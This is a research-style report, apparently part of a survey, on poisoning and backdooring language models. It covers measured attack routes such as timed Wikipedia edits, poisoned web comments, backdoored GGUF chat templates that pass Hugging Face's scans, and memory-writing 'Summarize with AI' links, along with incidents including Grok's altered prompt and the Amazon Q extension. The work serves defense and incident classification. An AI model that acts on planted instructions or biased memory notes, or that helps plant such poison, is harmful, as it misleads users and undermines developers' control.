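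Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. One secret rule depended on the number in a single position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's model applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. On this rule, both the attacker's model and the defender stayed near 50%, which is chance, although the attacker's model had memorised most of its training examples.

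The defender in this proof already has labelled examples of the trigger, which are usually the hardest thing to get. Kaneko also tried to find them by searching the backdoored model, using the exact payload. The search worked when the trigger required up to eight particular strings together, but mostly failed at ten. A backdoor can therefore still stay hidden in a poisoned model in practice.

None of these papers proves a minimum level of access, or a minimum number of poisoned examples, below which a backdoor is impossible. Kaneko's paper does include a standard lower bound from learning theory. To learn any rule from a class of VC dimension *d* with error at most ε and probability of failure at most δ, a learner needs, in the worst case, a number of labelled examples of at least the order of

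$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Kaneko applies this result to the defender. Because poisoning is a form of learning, the result should also limit an attacker, but only one who must be able to plant every rule in the class, including the hardest. It sets no useful minimum for one simple rule, such as producing gibberish after a fixed phrase, so the figure of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues is an experimental result, not a mathematical limit.

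## Measurements and incidents outside the laboratory

Researchers who test backdoors usually give themselves the access they need, by adding poisoned text to their own training data or loading an altered file on their own machines. A real attacker has to get text collected by a crawler and past several filters, persuade strangers to download a file, or break into a company's software. Several groups have measured how hard some of these steps are, and a few incidents provide evidence about the rest.

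### Expired domains and timed edits

Large collections of captioned images often contain only the captions and web addresses, so anyone training on them has to download the images from the original websites. If a website's owner lets the domain name lapse, an attacker can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the LAION-400M collection, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

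Researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the visits, but served no images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they also replaced 1,000 images that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000, then trained an image model on the result. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time.

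Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. In one dataset, a single domain had changed hands and now served different pictures, but the new pictures were a domain dealer's advertisements.

Six of the datasets have since added checksums that reveal a changed picture, so this attack is now partly blocked. The checksums also reject harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset, 2.9 million pictures were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their originals exactly. The attack doesn't carry over directly to language models, which are mostly trained on stored copies of web pages.

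Their second attack is closer to language models because it targets Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes twice a month. A false edit that is online when the software copies the article stays in that copy for good. The software works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach article *i*:

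$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}})$$

Here *t*<sub>0</sub> is the start of the current copying run, and the bracketed term is the time the software took to reach the article in the previous run. If that took five hours, the attacker edits the article shortly before the five-hour mark of the current run. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

A malicious edit fails if it is made after Wikipedia is copied, or so early that an editor removes it first. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into the copy. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. At 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get that many poisoned articles into the copy. Carlini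 and colleagues made no edits, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would stop most large attempts. They told Wikipedia about the weakness and suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back until editors had time to check it.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only a tiny part of modern training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a comment ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

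$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

They measured the first on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training text. For the others, they replaced real comments in saved pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the software used to prepare Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

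| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a recognisable comment system | 3.4% |
| The software that extracts the page's text keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Together, the last three steps keep 5.5% of pages, so the overall estimate is

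$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013 = 0.13\%$$

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At 0.13%, placing 250 poisoned pages would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would be on pages with nowhere to comment, however. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about

$$\frac{250}{0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 6{,}300$$

comments, if every website accepted them. Many would not, because of login requirements, spam filters and moderators. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they did not measure how many comments would get through.

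An attacker who commented on every suitable page in the archive would reach 0.13%, compared with the 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3 that come from Wikipedia. The 0.13% is therefore an upper limit, not a likely amount.

The figure of 250 documents also comes from poison documents made up mostly of gibberish, whereas Graf and colleagues tested short, readable comments. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. The gibberish payload, which takes the fewest documents to plant, may therefore also be the easiest to remove by accident.

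Graf and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that praised one company over a rival. The smallest share of this poisoned text they tried was 0.001% of the training tokens. For the largest model, that is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length they used. Only about 4% of comments on suitable pages survive, so an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments.

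At that level of poisoning, the largest model favoured the attacker's company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 53.6% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one. The preference was a lasting bias rather than a backdoor because it had no trigger.

Graf and colleagues found that attackers can't use advertisements to add text to Common Crawl's copies of other people's pages. A browser fetches an advertisement after loading the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without fetching the advertisement.

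### Poison that people already publish

Carlini and colleagues found no real poisoning in 2022, but there have since been clear attempts. Some opponents of AI run websites that feed bad text to training-data crawlers. One tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless series of linked, generated pages. Another, Poison Fountain, supplies text and program code with deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of such tools into real datasets.

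From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of these websites: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made maze and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. Common Crawl stored nothing from five other sites that people had announced on Reddit, for reasons such as the sites blocking AI crawlers.

Zhang and colleagues then searched part of FineWeb, a widely used training dataset, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. This is about what they would expect, because Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in the period they searched and about 3% of such pages pass FineWeb's filters.

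How much of this material survives filtering depends heavily on the filter. One public set of filters kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, another kept 13.0% and a third kept 0.1%. HalfLife's estimate rests on a single set of filters, so it could be far off for a developer who uses a different one. About two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code contained errors, but 93.6% of the code survived, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, because the filters check whether a document looks normal rather than whether it is correct.

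They are no better at detecting poison designed to plant a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tested three published sets of poisoned examples, including Rando and Tramèr's, and each set's pass rate was within 6.4 percentage points of the rate for its clean version.

The tools don't plant backdoors, since their output has no trigger. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on that output, so its effect is unknown, but they confirmed that an outsider with a website can get text into a public training dataset.

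### Model files on Hugging Face

Uploading an altered model file to a public website is much easier. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. GGUF accounted for roughly 89.5% of the compressed models on the platform.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several files with backdoored chat templates to Hugging Face to test whether its scans would flag them. Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware, unsafe file formats that can run code when opened, and other weaknesses. The researchers published a screenshot of one completed scan, which raised no warning about a backdoored Phi-4 model. The scanners treat templates as harmless text, so they do not check them for hidden instructions. The researchers then removed the files and did not try to measure how many people would have downloaded them.

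They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer. Neither had committed to a fix by the time the paper appeared.

They counted only 3,130 different templates in the 1.8 million files, about one for every 575 files, which suggests that a fix is practical. A reviewer who checked 50 templates a day could read all of them in about 63 working days, and afterwards the platform would need to check only new ones. Reviewers would still face the problem of telling malicious changes from legitimate ones, but they would have far fewer templates than files to check.

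These counts measure the opportunity for an attack and not the number of attacks.

### An unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change bypassed the company's review process and instructed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI then published Grok's system prompts, promised stricter checks on changes and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock.

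This incident confirms that someone with access to a system prompt can change a chatbot's answers for a very large number of people at once. The attacker needed to have an employee's access or to break in. xAI did not identify the person. Grok's output attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's statements about its company's internal affairs are not evidence.

The change was persistent, since it affected new conversations until xAI reversed it. It was not dormant, because the payload appeared in answers about business software. xAI's description does not rule out that the instruction applied only to one political topic and that Grok misapplied it to everything else. Some models made the same kind of mistake in the experiments with planted instructions. Nobody outside xAI can check whether Grok did, because the company did not publish the altered text.

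The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt for an incident that February. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed another directive from the prompt in July 2025, after the chatbot had begun using that name. Outside observers may be unable to tell an intruder's instruction from one the company itself chose badly.

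### An altered programming tool

In July 2025, someone attacked Amazon Q, an AI programming assistant, through ordinary software by adding malicious code to an extension that lets people use the assistant inside a popular code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), Amazon's build system held an access token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's automatic process included it in version 1.84.0.

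According to the official vulnerability record in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the malicious code in the Amazon Q extension would run whenever the extension started and was meant to call the assistant's command-line version. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the code's commands were intended to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped the call from working, and AWS found no changes to any customer's systems.

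The attacker tried to send an agent a harmful instruction through a trusted program and did not change the model. The instruction's only condition was that the program had started, so the attack is best described as an ordinary prompt injection delivered by tampered software, not a backdoor in the model. It took more access than planting a document would have, but it reached everyone who installed the new version, even if they opened nothing suspicious.

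### Links that write to an assistant's memory

The best evidence of attempts to plant lasting instructions comes from advertising. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens an assistant with a prefilled request. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. They reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, including one that sells security products. Free software lets a website owner add such a button with almost no work.

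The companies need only a web page or an email and a reader who clicks, not access to the assistant or its memory. Because the text arrives as the user's own message, a defence that treats retrieved documents as untrusted might not apply to it.

Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. Their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. The tests of commercial assistants by Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that some of these attempts could succeed.

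Whether these attempts count as backdoors depends on their wording. A note that tells the assistant to trust a company in general is only persistent manipulation. But one of the 50 prompts asked the assistant to treat a financial blog as its main source in future conversations about finance and cryptocurrency. If an assistant stored that note and used it only when the user asked about those topics, it would have all three marks of a backdoor. The payload would be only a biased recommendation, but bad financial advice can cost the user a lot of money.

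### A hoax that chatbots found by searching

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a false article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's AI products repeated the claim to people who asked, but Claude did not. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted Germain's account under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026).

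The speed suggests that the chatbots found the article by searching the web, not through training. Developers don't normally collect new text, train a model on it and release the result within a day, but many chatbots can search the web while they answer. Germain also reports that some chatbots said the article might be a joke, and that they seemed to take it more seriously for a while after he added a line saying it was not satire. If the answers changed because the page did, the chatbots must have been reading the page rather than recalling it from training.

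A tester can distinguish the two explanations by asking the same question with web search turned off, or after the author has deleted the page and search engines have dropped it. The claim should then disappear if it came from retrieval and remain if the model learned it in training. A claim that first came from retrieval may also be learned later, if a crawler collects the page and a later model trains on it.

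The hoax is persistent manipulation in the sense that it can affect anyone who asks while the page is online. It is not a prompt injection, since the article contained no instruction. Nor is it a backdoor, since the only condition was that someone asked about the article's subject, which is true of any false web page. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain explained that he had heard manipulating chatbots could be this easy and that people were doing it all over the internet. Nobody else had written about his page's subject, which probably made it easier for a single source to determine the answer.

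### A jailbreak that a model may have learned

The incident closest to a true backdoor in training data is also the least certain. The original account is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), by a security researcher and a well-known writer of jailbreaks. It claims that jailbreak text on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had become part of the training data for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A later summary by the security company Lakera presents the claim as fact. According to Lakera, the model learned to follow the planted instructions whenever a certain phrase appeared, months later and without internet access.

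This could happen in principle, but Souly and colleagues planted harmful compliance only in fine-tuning, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues failed to plant it in pretraining. Putting text on the web for a developer to collect may therefore not be enough.

There is also a simpler explanation, that this was an ordinary jailbreak and would have worked on a model that had never seen it. To rule this out, someone would have to show several things:

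1. The text was in the training data. DeepSeek could search its own records. Outsiders could run the model without internet access and test whether it can complete unusual passages from the GitHub files word for word.
2. The phrase works better than similar phrases. If newly invented jailbreaks in the same style succeed just as often, the planted one has no special effect.
3. The phrase doesn't work on comparable models that never trained on the text, such as models from before its publication.
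4. Removing the text removes the effect. The strongest test would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their data includes the GitHub files, then try each copy with and without the phrase.

The first test would show only that the model had seen the text. The fourth would show that the text caused the behaviour, but running it on a large model is expensive, and only DeepSeek has the original data. Researchers could run it on a smaller model, which would show whether the effect is possible but not whether it occurred in R1.

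In a similar case from about the same time, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with an 11-word message that made its search tool fetch instructions he had put online months earlier, according to the news site The Stack. The instructions reached the model through a search, so this was an ordinary prompt injection, though Lakera lists it under data poisoning too. The model need not have learned anything from the instructions, although the months between planting and using them make the attack look like a trained backdoor.

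### What incident reports miss

None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor in the strict sense:

| Case | What the attacker wrote to | Known effect | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain and Nepenthes | web pages meant for crawlers | text in public archives, one page in FineWeb | attempted sabotage without a trigger |
| Grok, May 2025 | system prompt | unwanted political answers to many users | persistent manipulation |
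| Amazon Q, July 2025 | code of an extension | none, because of a syntax error | ordinary injection through altered software |
| "Summarize with AI" links | a link, and through it the assistant's memory | not measured | persistent manipulation, or a backdoor if the note waits for a subject |
| Hot-dog hoax, 2026 | the author's own web page | false answers within a day | persistent manipulation by false information |
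| Qwen 2.5-Max, 2025 | web pages that a search tool found | reported jailbreak | ordinary injection |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | files on GitHub | reported jailbreak, cause unproven | possible backdoor |

Public reports can also change the details of a case as they repeat it. Microsoft found about 50 prompts from 31 companies, but the OECD's AI-written incident database entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), gives the number of companies as more than 50. The first version of Amazon's bulletin, preserved in a copy of the AWS notice, mentioned only an attempted change that had not affected end users. Two days later, Amazon confirmed that it had distributed the malicious code to customers. Anyone who counts incidents from summaries risks counting attempts as successes and cases involving search as cases involving training.

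Companies also rarely publish the details researchers need to classify an attack, such as the exact text of the planted instruction and how often the behaviour appeared with and without the suspected trigger. xAI's decision to publish Grok's prompts helps researchers examine later changes, but not the change that led to the decision.

The larger gap comes from instructions that stay dormant. People noticed the change to Grok because it affected answers on every subject. They might have missed an instruction that stayed inactive until someone asked about one company or one election. If a planted rule applies to one request in 100,000, someone who tests the system with 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 1% chance of triggering it. A user who triggers it sees a single strange answer, which is easy to dismiss as an ordinary model error.
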